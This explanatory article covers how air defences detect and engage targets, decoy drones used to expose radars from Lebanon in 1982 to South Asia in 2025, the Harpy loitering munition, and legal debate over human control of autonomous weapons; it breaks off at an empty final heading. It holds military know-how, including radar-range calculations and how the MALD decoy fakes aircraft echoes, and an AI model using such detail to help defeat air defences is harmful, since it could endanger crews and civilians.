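# Autonomous weapons, decoy drones and human control in attacks on air defences

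## How air defences decide what to shoot at, and where people come in

Air defences are the radars, command posts, guns, missiles and jammers that find and stop aircraft, missiles and drones. Machines have long done much of this work. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. In *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems. These systems are automated because people passing messages to one another cannot match their speed. The British Rapier missile system, for example, took six seconds from detecting a target to launching at it.

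Attackers have long used decoys against such defences, and decoys have recently become cheap. They are flying objects that look to sensors like an aircraft, a missile or an armed drone. Some fly ahead of the real attack and others fly in the middle of it. The defenders then have more objects to sort in the same few minutes, which gives them a reason to let software do more of the sorting and perhaps the shooting. Attackers also have a reason to automate, because a distant operator may be too slow to pick out a radar that switches on for a minute and then stops transmitting. Whether anyone is still in control at that point depends on details such as which step of the process a person takes part in, what is on the screen, and how many seconds remain.

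### From an echo to a shot

The U.S. Army's manual for air and missile defence, *FM 3-01* (2020), divides an engagement into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engagement, and assessment. Other services use different terms for much the same sequence. Suppose a single echo appears at the edge of a missile battery's radar coverage, at night, in wartime.

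When a radar first detects an object, it provides very little information about it. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing, and the delay of the echo gives the distance. Software separates the echo from noise and marks it on the screen. The crew's decision comes earlier, when it chooses whether to have the radar on. A transmitting radar reveals its position, and some missiles home in on the signal, so the U.S. Army teaches its units to delay transmitting until late in the engagement where they can.

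The distance at which a radar first picks up an object depends on the object's radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how large it appears to the radar. An object with a cross-section of one square metre returns as strong an echo as a perfectly reflecting sphere about 1.13 metres across. Physical size is a poor guide to cross-section. A flat metal plate of one square metre has a cross-section of about 140 square metres when it squarely faces a radar working at 1 gigahertz, and almost none once it turns away. Typical values are 0.01 square metres for a bird, 0.5 for a missile and 5 to 100 for a fighter.

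The link between cross-section and range is a matter of geometry. The radar's pulse spreads out on its way to the object, so the power that arrives falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out again on the way back, which costs another square. If σ is the cross-section and R the distance, the returning power is proportional to σ/R⁴. A radar needs some minimum of returning power to detect anything, and solving for the distance at which the echo just reaches that minimum gives

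R_max ∝ σ^(1/4)

A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, so 100 times the cross-section gives about 3.2 times the range. A radar that detects a 0.5-square-metre missile at 50 kilometres would detect a 50-square-metre fighter at about 158 kilometres, if neither the horizon nor jamming interfered. If both flew at 900 kilometres an hour, the radar would give a little over three minutes of warning for the missile and ten and a half for the fighter.

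As more echoes return, the mark becomes a track, a record of the object's successive positions. Software uses the track to calculate the object's speed, heading and height, and to predict where it is going. Software does almost all of this work because there can be too many objects for people to follow. The Russian S-400 system can reportedly track more than 300 targets at once, according to SIPRI. The person at the console watches the symbols move and may notice one behaving oddly.

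The next step is classification, which means trying to determine what type of object it is. It could be an airliner, a fighter, a cruise missile or a one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target. The U.S. Army pairs classification with a task it calls discrimination, which means separating objects of interest from everything else. The Army's example is telling an enemy aircraft from a decoy.

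The software has little evidence to use at this step. It has the object's track and its signature, meaning whatever the sensors pick up of its radar echo, heat, sound, radio emissions or shape. Because the radar measures distance separately, the software can estimate the object's radar cross-section from the strength of the echo. But the cross-section of the same jet can vary nearly a hundredfold with the angle from which the radar views it, so the estimate is of limited help in identifying the object.

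SIPRI found that air defence systems generally identify targets by trajectory and velocity. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, is a simple example. Its software checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. These tests form a target profile, the general pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. None of the tests shows what is inside the object. If there is time to ask for it, a person can use information from outside the profile, such as an intelligence report or a call from an observer who heard an engine.

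Identification means working out whose object it is. A radio system called identification friend or foe sends a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft with a working transponder answers. SIPRI points out that the system can positively confirm only friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy bomber, a decoy, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. To protect airliners, crews also enter civilian flight paths into the air defence system and mark zones where firing is safe. Software checks objects against this information, and doubtful cases usually go to a person, who follows rules of engagement that a higher command wrote beforehand.

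If nothing has cleared the contact by this point, software estimates what it threatens and where and when it will hit. Israel's Iron Dome, for instance, predicts where a rocket will land to determine whether to fire an interceptor missile at it. When several contacts arrive together, software ranks them by parameters that people set in advance. At least on paper, a designated commander decides whether to fire. The U.S. Army calls the line of commanders who can authorise an engagement the "kill chain", and its doctrine delegates that authority to the lowest level possible.

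How the battery fires depends on how much time is left. With enough time, the crew can launch one missile, check the result, and launch another only if the first one missed. With less, they fire two or more almost together. In heavy saturation, when more objects arrive at once than a defence can track, sort or shoot down, gunners with fire-and-forget missiles take one shot at each target and go on to the next without checking. Each extra contact may therefore draw a missile, and it also uses up time, which rules out the most economical way of firing at the others, launching one missile and checking the result before launching another.

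In the last step, assessment, the crew or the system judges whether the target is gone and whether to shoot again. A destroyed decoy counts as a success because its track stops, even though the battery has used one or two interceptors on it. Someone may have to examine the wreckage on the ground to establish what the missile hit.

### Decoys, mass launches and swarms

The US Air Force's Miniature Air Launched Decoy, or MALD, imitates how fighters and bombers appear to enemy radar operators. In *Miniature Air Launched Decoy (MALD) and Miniature Air Launched Decoy – Jammer (MALD-J)*, part of its review of the 2016 fiscal year, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, described the decoy's job as "deceiving, distracting, or saturating" those operators and their defences.

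One purpose of decoys is to make a defence reveal itself. According to the trade publication Defense Industry Daily, a crew facing a wave of apparent aircraft must either shut down and hide or switch on and expose its position. Both choices are dangerous if real aircraft are flying behind the decoys. The other purpose is to make the defence waste ammunition. In Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Air Force warns of threat from decoy drones*, Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, named exhausting air defences as the main goal of Russia's decoys. A crew that fires at a decoy both uses up a missile and reveals its position.

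Neither purpose requires fooling the defenders for long, or at all. Even if they know that most of the contacts are harmless, they cannot safely ignore any of them until they can tell which ones are harmless.

News reports often call such attacks swarms, which confuses swarms with mass launches. Drones in a true swarm coordinate with one another in flight. They may exchange messages and divide up the work, or each may simply react to its neighbours, as birds in a flock do. In a mass launch, many drones set off together, but each follows a route programmed before take-off. MALD fits this second description, since according to the Air Force Armament Museum's *ADM-160 MALD*, the decoys can go out as a formation but each flies a preprogrammed mission.

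Much of what the press calls a swarm is a mass launch. When Associated Press reporters wrote of "swarms" in ABC News' *Operation False Target* (2024), they meant the large number of drones in Russian attacks, at least 1,889 in October of that year. A mass launch and a swarm may look almost the same on radar at first, but the difference matters a good deal for control. In a mass launch people choose the routes before takeoff, while in a swarm software keeps making choices during the flight.

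### Where the person stands

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a very similar definition in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and diplomats in Geneva have been negotiating their own definition. The Dutch peace organisation PAX explains in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that, in practice, there is a period after someone deploys the weapon when it can apply force to a target that no person has directly approved.

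By that standard, a Phalanx in automatic mode qualifies, and PAX counts it among the early types. The definition does not require intelligence. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts borrow the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which acts on what its sensors detect but is not very smart.

There are three usual arrangements between the person and the weapon:

- A person approves each attack. The system finds and proposes a target, then waits. The common label is "human in the loop".
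- A person supervises. The system fires by itself within limits that people have set, and the operator can abort. This is "human on the loop".
- No person is involved after launch. The weapon finds its target and strikes it, and nobody can call it back. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to dive on, work in this way.

Weapons that wait for approval fall outside the definition of autonomy, at least while they are in that mode. The qualification is needed because one system can often run in several modes. According to SIPRI, crews of the Patriot and Iron Dome missile systems choose between approval and supervision according to how close and how serious the threat is. The US Navy reserves the fully automatic mode of its Aegis combat system for self-defence against anti-ship missiles. Guns like the Phalanx probably run under supervision as a matter of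 course, since they are the last thing between the missile and the ship. (SIPRI offers this as an assumption, because armed forces publish little about their settings.)

When many targets appear at once, approval can be only slightly safer than supervision, though it looks much safer on paper. If sixty contacts appear three minutes before the first of them arrives, one operator has three seconds for each, whether the task is to approve attacks or to veto them. Bode and Watts studied five cases in which air defences shot down civilian airliners or friendly military aircraft, and concluded that automation had minimised the operator's role while making it "impossibly complex". The operator has less to do, but must still judge within seconds whether the machine is right. This is the reason for the demand for "meaningful human control", which would require the person to do more than press a button.

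International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, also requires judgement from those who plan and carry out attacks. It places three basic duties on them. Distinction means that they may aim only at military targets and must tell these apart from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precautions oblige them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

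A crew that shoots down a decoy breaks none of these rules, since the decoy is military equipment. Sending one is also lawful, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that codifies the duties lists decoys among the permitted ruses of war. Decoys create legal danger less directly, because a crew that has spent an hour firing at everything that approaches will find it harder to recognise an airliner, and falling interceptors and wreckage can hit civilians. Autonomous weapons add another difficulty because, the ICRC argues, the user probably does not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

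Crews can misidentify aircraft even when they have accurate data and no decoy is involved. On 3 July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. By SIPRI's account, the ship's Aegis system had detected the aircraft accurately and notified the crew that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and already expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending combat aircraft.

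With a decoy, by contrast, the data themselves mislead, so a calm, well-trained crew can read them correctly and still reach the wrong answer. Automatic fire depends on the classification step because the system applies the target profile there. Human approval depends on it just as much, because the operator is usually looking at a symbol produced by the same sensors and software. Requiring the operator to approve fire rather than supervise it does not correct the symbol. A different kind of evidence might correct it. Ihnat said that Ukrainian crews cannot at first tell a decoy from an armed drone, but can do so later by sound or sight, when it is close enough to hear.

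## Decoy aircraft used to expose radars, from Lebanon in 1982 to South Asia in 2025

Attackers have sent unmanned aircraft ahead to pose as crewed ones, waited for missile crews to switch on their radars or fire, and then struck the batteries that had given away their positions. Israel did this to Syria in Lebanon in 1982, and the US-led coalition did it to Iraq in 1991. Reportedly, Azerbaijan also did it to Armenian forces in 2020, and India did it to Pakistan in 2025. In all the published accounts, human defenders, not machines, decided to switch on the radars or fire, as the attackers wanted.

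### Syria's batteries in the Bekaa Valley

Israel's first attempt to use decoy aircraft against air defences failed. *Defending the Sky* (Tovy, 2024), a history of Israeli drones, describes an attack on Syrian missile batteries on 7 October 1973, the second day of the Yom Kippur War. The Israeli air force sent in Chukars, small American drones normally used as practice targets. The Syrians fired at them, but the squadron had launched them too early, and no Israeli aircraft arrived while the batteries were reloading. The attackers hit two fixed batteries and none of the mobile ones, lost six Phantom jets, and had no decoys left. Decoys help only if the attacker is in position to strike during the few minutes when radars are on and launchers are empty.

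By the summer of 1982 Syria had 19 batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Many had stood in the same spots for over a year, while Israeli reconnaissance drones recorded their positions and radar frequencies. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a case study for a US Air Force staff college, reconstructs the attack of 9 June. The slow reconnaissance drones arrived first and probably aroused little interest, since the Syrians saw them all the time. A large force of decoys followed, made up of air-launched Samsons and ground-launched Delilahs. Their speed and appearance on radar roughly matched those of attacking jets, and the Syrian crews launched most of their available missiles at them. Once the radars were on and the crews were reloading, Israel began jamming, shelling the sites and firing missiles that home in on radar signals. Aircraft then bombed what was left. Neither Clary nor Tovy gives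 the number of decoys.

The Syrian command had tried to make its crews' task easier. David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force, recalls in the Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century* that Syria ordered its own aircraft to land as soon as the attack began, and that within five minutes none was in the air. The missile crews could then fire without identifying each contact first, because anything still flying was Israeli. But the order did not help them with discrimination, which meant telling Israeli aircraft from decoys and other objects not worth a missile.

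Within the hour, Syria had sent up fighters to disrupt the attack, and the Israelis were shooting them down. Ivry's controllers wanted to intercept aircraft without identifying them first, but he held the controllers back because they might have hit Israeli aircraft. Partly for the same reason, he ended the attack on the batteries early, without consulting the chief of staff, who was sitting next to him.

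According to Clary, Israel had also shaped the defenders' expectations by holding a series of exercises near its northern border that doubled as rehearsals. Palestinian and Syrian forces reacted to the first five and then stopped reacting. Israel invaded instead of holding a ninth exercise.

Accounts differ on how many batteries were destroyed, mostly because they count different things. Clary reports that 17 of 19 were destroyed in ten minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), which relies heavily on Ivry, reports that all 19 were destroyed within two hours. Ivry himself, in the Italian Ministry of Defence volume, says that 13 were certainly destroyed, with two confirmations each, and that six were "paralyzed", with one confirmation each and no radar transmitting. Tovy counts 30 over three days, because Syria moved in new batteries overnight. These figures come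 from the Israeli side, but the accounts agree that the defence collapsed.

How much the decoys contributed is harder to establish. Clary had only open sources, since Israel had not declassified the operation, and he gives a large role to the E-2C, a radar aircraft that directed the Israeli fighters. Ivry writes that Israel publicised the E-2C as a cover story for other activity, and adds in the Italian Ministry of Defence volume that the aircraft had many difficulties over land. At least one prominent part of the open record was therefore deliberately misleading, and the account of the decoys comes from the same record. That account is still plausible, because Israel had tried the method nine years earlier and knew what had gone wrong.

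### Chukars over Baghdad

The United States used Chukar drones against Iraq in 1991, in an operation called Scathe Mean. Arms Control Wonk's *Scathe Mean in Desert Storm* (2015), by the nuclear weapons scholar Jeffrey Lewis, reports that the Air Force secretly flew 40 of the drones to Saudi Arabia, along with 26 trucks and the people to launch them. The plan was to get the Iraqis to turn on their radars, with many strike aircraft following behind the drones. Van Geffen (2021) likewise writes that the drones would create false targets and help the radar-hunting F-4G Wild Weasels find Iraqi radars.

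The most detailed figures come from an enthusiasts' site, dstorm.eu. It lists 38 planned launches, 37 of them successful, generally in groups of three, as a diversion for the second wave of attacks on the first night. Iraqi aircraft intercepted one group. The rest flew more than 500 kilometres in about 48 minutes, then circled Baghdad for up to 20 minutes. Iraqi radars searched for them, and coalition aircraft "immediately destroyed" the radars.

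That last step is probably too simple. Davis (2002), in *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*, warns that his mission descriptions follow what the planners intended, which did not always happen, and the same caution applies to every account of that night. He also reports that gunners in Baghdad were firing heavily 20 minutes before the first bombs were due on the city, with no coalition aircraft overhead, and that many missile radars there were on five minutes later. The Iraqis were apparently reacting to attacks on their border radars, so some of the Baghdad radars did not need decoys to make them transmit.

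The decoys were also one measure among many. Major General John Corder, who directed air operations for the US command, listed them in a U.S. Naval Institute article alongside jamming, radar-homing missiles and precision-guided bombs. The first strikes targeted the centres that connected Iraq's radars, guns and missiles. According to Davis, the planners expected that without these centres the batteries would fall back on an "autonomous mode". Here the term means that each crew would have to rely on its own radar or eyesight, without information from other radars, not that machines would choose targets. Such a crew has fewer ways to find out that the aircraft on its screen is a practice target.

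After a few days, Iraqi crews began firing their missiles without turning on the radar when coalition aircraft were near, according to an *Aviation Week & Space Technology* report cited by Lewis. *The Electronic Storm*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a similar account of crews who "just shot the missiles in the air". One such missile hit an aircraft, which got home with holes in it. Keeping the radar off protected the crews but made the missiles almost useless. The decoys alone don't explain the change, since radar-homing missiles threatened any crew that transmitted, whatever had prompted it to do so.

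Lewis is more worried about the Soviet Union, which the United States was not trying to fool. The Chukars looked a good deal like a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the United States had agreed to scrap under a 1987 treaty with Moscow, and the unit that launched them had trained crews for that missile. Lewis thinks that if Moscow had found out about the deployment, no reassurance would have persuaded it that these were only decoys.

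### Biplanes over Nagorno-Karabakh

On the second day of the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan in September 2020, the Armenian defence forces published a video of a surface-to-air missile being aimed at a slow, low-flying object. Fogel and Mathewson (2021) identify it as an Antonov An-2, a single-engined biplane that the Soviet Union first built in the 1940s for agricultural work. Azerbaijan had evidently converted several of these crop dusters to fly without a crew. By 5 October, according to Overt Defense's *Azerbaijan Reportedly Convert Ancient AN-2 Biplanes into Drones* (2020), cameras had recorded Armenian forces shooting down about half a dozen. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many flew.

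Accounts differ on how Azerbaijan flew its An-2 biplanes. *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that Azerbaijan reportedly fitted them with remote controls. Scramble's *Azerbaijani "unmanned" An-2 biplanes* describes a cruder method, in which a pilot took off, pointed the aircraft at the Armenian lines, tied the controls in place with belts and parachuted out. Defense Mirror's *Azerbaijan Used Unmanned Bi planes to Locate Armenian Air Defence* repeats that story, but both articles took it from the same Russian website, so they count as one report. Armenian statements don't settle the matter. Armenia said that the pilot of one An-2 was missing, but on 1 October, Middle East Eye reported, a military spokesperson said that no pilot had ejected from another.

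Can Kasapoglu, a Turkish defence analyst, told Middle East Eye that Armenian crews followed Russian practice and kept their systems off until they saw a threat. The An-2 biplanes could get the crews to switch them on without a new shape, he said, as long as they looked like military drones on radar. According to the Royal Australian Air Force, Armenian defences fired at the decoys, and Azerbaijan then located the defences and destroyed them with drones. Some of those drones were loitering munitions such as the Israeli-made Harop.

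UAS Vision's *Azerbaijan Used Unmanned Antonov Decoys to Reveal Russian S-300s*, reprinting Middle East Eye, quotes an unnamed senior official who said that Azerbaijan had at first struggled to find Armenia's concealed S-300 long-range missile systems. Azerbaijan's military claims to have destroyed six of them. That count comes from the winning side, covers the whole war, and does not separate the systems exposed by the biplanes from those found in other ways. The film is good evidence that the biplanes flew and that Armenian crews fired at them. The evidence that Armenia lost its batteries because they fired is mostly official statements and analysts' inference. The Royal Australian Air Force adds that Azerbaijan had outspent Armenia on its military for twenty years, which would have given it an advantage even without the decoys.

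### Target drones over Pakistan

The Indian case is the least certain of the four. India began striking targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and said the next day that it had hit air defence radars at several locations. Indian news outlets later reported, citing unnamed officials, that on the night of 9 to 10 May the air force had sent pilotless target aircraft that imitated its fighters. Some reports identified them as the Indian Lakshya and the British-designed Banshee, which, like the Chukar, are practice targets for gunners. In this account, Pakistan switched on its radars, including those of its Chinese-made HQ-9 missile systems, and India attacked them with loitering munitions before firing cruise missiles at air bases. The reports gave no firm number of decoys.

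Pakistan's armed forces announced that they had shot down dozens of Indian drones, and presented this as a success. Both sides could be describing the same events, since a target drone that Pakistan destroyed may already have exposed a radar, as India intended. Commercial satellite images confirmed damage at several Pakistani air bases, but they can't show whether radar crews had been tracking decoys beforehand. Until one of the governments publishes more, the use of decoys remains a claim in the Indian press, though a credible one, because the method is old and the equipment is ordinary.

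### Decoys that can change their type

The US Air Force's MALD does more than fly at a fighter's speed. It can also alter the type of aircraft it appears to be. Griessel (2026), in *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets*, explains that it receives the enemy radar's pulses and sends back altered copies. It changes them in three respects:

- **Length.** A large aircraft returns an echo that is spread out slightly in time, because some parts of it are farther from the radar than others. The decoy spreads out its reply, so that a small object seems to have the depth of a large one.
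- **Engine.** The turning blades of a jet engine chop up a radar echo in a characteristic way. The decoy adds a similar pattern, which can match an engine of a particular size.
- **Strength and polarisation.** The decoy keeps varying the power of the signal and the orientation of its waves, both of which change in a real aircraft's echo with the angle of view.

The decoy's design is secret, and Griessel takes this explanation from a Boeing patent on the general technique. If the explanation is right, the decoy fakes several of the features that air defence software could use to tell aircraft apart. Checking the same radar echo more carefully may then only make the crew more confident in a wrong identification.

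Griessel points out that MALD is especially useful ahead of stealth aircraft such as the F-35, because the decoy then looks bigger on radar than the aircraft it protects. Suppose a decoy imitates a fighter with a radar cross-section of 5 square metres, and the stealth aircraft behind it has the cross-section of a bird, 0.01 square metres. (The real figure is secret, so this one is only an illustration.) The ratio is 500, and its fourth root is about 4.7. By the fourth-root rule for radar range, a radar that detects the decoy at 150 kilometres would not detect the stealth aircraft until it was about 32 kilometres away, so the crew would see only decoys for most of the approach.

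MALD first flew in 1999. Kantor (2026), in *Updated US Decoy System Puts Non-Existent Fighter Jets On Enemy Radars*, reports that its maker, Raytheon, restarted production in mid-July 2026. Griessel attributes the restart to demand from the war in Ukraine and the US campaign against Iran. Kantor gives MALD's range as about 575 miles (925 kilometres) and says Ukraine has used it against Russia. Raytheon also makes MALD-J, a version that can jam radars.

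The US Army wants to use drones for deception too. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reported in October that deception was emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. The concept describes how the Army means to fight, and it may be years before units can do so on any scale. The Army can draw some lessons from Ukraine, where the defenders also use deception. Stars and Stripes (2026) described a report by authors attached to an American-led command in Germany that studies the war. It covers the dummy Patriot missile batteries that Ukrainians build from wood, metal and salvaged equipment. Russian analysts can sometimes recognise a dummy when they look closely, but the report concluded that by then it has served its purpose by delaying the attack and giving the real battery time to fire or move.

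### When a trick is lawful

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits decoys as ruses of war but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief. The protocol's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Israel, the United States, Azerbaijan and India have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards both the permission and the prohibition as customary law, which binds every state.

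Using a Chukar drone to imitate a fighter is clearly lawful. The crew that sees it believes it is looking at a military aircraft, which it may attack at once, so the deception gives it no legal reason to hold fire.

On the published facts, Azerbaijan's use of the An-2 was a ruse. Farmers use this sort of aircraft, but legal protection depends on an aircraft's status, and a biplane that an air force flies at enemy lines is a military object whatever it was designed for. If Kasapoglu is right, Azerbaijan wanted the Armenians to take the An-2s for military drones and shoot at them, which is the opposite of claiming protection for them.

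The answer would change if an attacker left the biplane in civilian markings, or had it transmit a civil flight's code, so that a battery would hold its fire while the aircraft came close enough to bomb the crew. That would be perfidy if anyone died. The law is less clear if the false crop duster carries no weapon, but the crew hesitates because it looks civilian and a different drone kills them in the meantime. The protocol doesn't specify how directly the killing must follow from the pretence, so lawyers can argue either side.

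Even when the rule on perfidy permits a decoy of a civilian aircraft type, the decoy endangers people flying the real aircraft. An air-defence crew that has met several armed or apparently booby-trapped crop dusters, or has lost a neighbouring battery after one flew past, has good reason to distrust the next. The crew must still do what is feasible to check that its target is military, but such decoys make that check harder.

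### What the crews could have done differently

Requiring a person to approve every shot would have changed little in these operations, because people were already doing so. An observer could have recognised an An-2 by eye, but a Chukar over Baghdad at night was much harder to identify, particularly for a battery that had lost contact with the rest of the network.

Even a crew that suspects a trick may be right to fire. Let *p* be the chance that a contact is a real attacker, *L* the loss if a real attacker gets through, and *C* the cost of engaging, which includes the missile and the danger of exposing the battery. Firing makes sense when

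*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If letting a bomber through would be ten times as bad as engaging a contact, the crew should fire whenever it puts the chance of a real aircraft above one in ten. Firing would still be the better choice if the crew knew that the attacker had sent eight decoys with every aircraft, because one contact in nine would be real. The calculation is crude because it treats each contact separately, which a battery with six missiles cannot do for long. But it explains how decoys can work even against a careful crew that knows most contacts are decoys.

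The calculation changes when engaging becomes so dangerous that *C* approaches *L*. The Iraqi crews reached that point once a radar signal was likely to draw a missile, and they stopped transmitting. To destroy such a battery, an attacker has to catch its radar during the short periods when it is on, and a crewed aircraft can't wait overhead all day for that.

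## The Harpy, a weapon that picks out radars by itself

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that can circle over an area for hours, wait for a radar to switch on, and dive on it. It weighs about 135 kilograms and has a wingspan of roughly two metres. Iraqi crews hid from aircraft in 1991 by switching off their radars, but a crew hiding from a Harpy this way would have to keep its radar off for most of a day, without knowing whether the weapon was there.

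Before launch, people decide which area to search, when to send the weapon, and which class of radar counts as a target. They do not need to know where any radar is, and the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises this as an advantage. The Harpy launches from a canister on a truck or ship and flies a search pattern. Its passive seeker receives radar signals but transmits none. If a signal meets the stored criteria, the weapon dives into the source.

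In its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025), IAI describes the Harpy as "fully autonomous and independent" and as a fire-and-forget weapon. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) class it among the few weapons that choose their own targets without a human able to watch and intervene.

### Why an ordinary anti-radar missile needs a known target

The American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, or HARM, also homes in on radar signals, but a pilot fires it at a particular radar. Scharre and Horowitz explain the difference by comparing flight times. A HARM has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. They give the Harpy a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. IAI now claims up to nine hours.

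A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a crew switches on its radar at random moments, once every two hours on average. The chance that it does so at least once in *t* hours is

P = 1 − e^(−t/2)

The chance of a radar appearing is about 4 per cent during the HARM's four and a half minutes, and 95 per cent for a weapon that spends six hours over the area, assuming its seeker can pick up the radar from anywhere on its search pattern. Firing a HARM in the hope that a radar will appear would waste the missile nearly every time, so the pilot has to find a radar first, whereas a Harpy can be launched before anyone has found one.

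Scharre and Horowitz point out that the Harpy's sensor and software need not be more advanced than the missile's. The Harpy selects its own target mainly because it can stay in the air for a long time.

### The Harop, the Mini Harpy and their buyers

The Harpy's age is a little uncertain. In 2025, IAI claimed more than 40 years of operational experience with it, but the usual date for its first test is 1989. The company may be counting earlier work. Scharre and Horowitz list Turkey, South Korea, India and China as buyers, and mention an allegation that China copied the design. China bought its Harpys in 1994 and sent them back to Israel for an upgrade in 2004. The United States objected because it feared China could use them against Taiwanese and American forces.

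The larger Harop entered service in 2009, according to Deagel's *Harop*, an entry in an online weapons database. It carries a camera, and FlightGlobal reports that an operator can select targets by satellite link while it circles. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) says that a remote operator supervises the weapon and can abort the attack. The brochure also advertises "autonomous platform operation", which may refer only to flying and navigation.

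Such wording is hard to interpret. Watts and Bode warn in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* that public information about these weapons is often vague and sometimes contradictory, and that a feature described in a brochure may never have been deployed. We therefore can't tell from the brochures whether an operator approved each Harop strike over Nagorno-Karabakh.

The newer Mini Harpy combines the two kinds of seeker in a 45-kilogram weapon. IAI told Janes that operators keep control "up to the last moment", while IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and engagement of targets "of all types". Both can be true, because IAI sells the weapon both as fully autonomous and with a person in the loop. An investigator would have trouble telling from the wreckage which mode the user had chosen.

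| Weapon | Time in the air | What guides it | Who picks the individual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | Radar signals | A person, before launch |
| Harpy | 6–9 hours | Radar signals | The weapon |
| Harop | 6–9 hours | Camera and infrared | An operator, during the flight |
| Mini Harpy | 1–2 hours | Radar signals, camera and infrared | Either, depending on the mode |

The endurance figures for the three Israeli weapons come from Palladyne AI's *Battle-Proven Loitering Munitions*. In June 2026 Palladyne, an American company, acquired the exclusive right to build them in the United States, according to Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026). The company first sought to win a US Army competition for weapons that can strike air defences more than 100 kilometres away. The Army planned to award a prototype agreement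 worth $100–200 million in October. It had not asked for a seeker that homes in on radars, but Palladyne meant to offer one as an extra. The company also plans to add software that lets the drones share sensor data with one another and with other vehicles.

For a long time, few weapons like the Harpy existed, even though the technology was decades old. Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), explains this by arguing that armed forces have practical reasons to keep a person connected to a weapon. That person can prevent it from hitting friendly troops or civilians, or from missing and wasting an expensive munition. He saw the Harop as part of that pattern. But he also expected jamming to force a choice between a weapon that attacks only what a person has already selected and one that may select its own targets, a choice the Mini Harpy leaves to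 the buyer.

### Does choosing a class count as choosing a target?

People disagree about whether the person who decides to launch a Harpy has also decided what it will hit.

Those who think the Harpy remains under human control point out that the user has fixed the area, the period and the type of target. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that limits and targeting parameters set in advance can preserve control and clear responsibility, even if nobody watches the weapon afterwards. In the Geneva talks, the Netherlands has taken a similar position, known as the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack.

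The Harpy suits this argument better than most weapons. A missile battery's radar is a military object wherever it stands, and few civilian objects transmit a similar signal. The Harpy's rules for matching signals are probably simple too. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, describes older systems such as Aegis and Patriot as running on fixed if-then rules, so people can in principle specify their behaviour completely. If the Harpy works the same way, its user can know exactly which signals will trigger an attack.

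Critics reply that a user can know what triggers the weapon without knowing which target it will strike. In its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, the British campaign group Article 36 takes up the ICRC's point about the user's ignorance and attributes it to the sensors, whose processing determines the exact target after the last human decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call the Dutch approach "overly permissive", but they also doubt that any single formula can suit every weapon and use.

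Scharre and Horowitz's definitions support the critics on this point, although neither man campaigns for a ban. They compare the Harpy with an American bomb that releases several smaller munitions, each of which homes in on a tank. The pilot may not know which munition will hit which tank, but does know that a particular group of tanks is there and has decided to attack it. Someone who sends a Harpy after "any radar of this type in this valley" has only described a category, without knowing how many such radars are there, if any. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon makes the same distinction by requiring an operator to have selected individual targets or "specific target groups", and diplomats in Geneva have argued over similar words.

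Choosing the area can still be a substantial and difficult decision. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. Naval officers told Scharre that the Navy withdrew it partly because nobody was sure how to use it. Officers didn't know where to fire it unless they knew roughly where the Soviet ships were, and if they had known precisely, an ordinary homing missile would have been enough. This supports the view that choosing an area takes judgement, but it also shows that the judgement is limited by the user's information about the area.

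Choosing targets by class is harder to justify when the class is harder to recognise. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), Horowitz describes a loitering munition that flies to an area and runs an image classifier, software trained to recognise objects in pictures, until it finds a Russian tank. The user makes the same kind of decision as with a Harpy. But a radar can be detected by its transmissions, while a tank may be half hidden under a tree, and it is much harder to predict which pictures the software will mistake for a tank.

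### A radar beside a clinic

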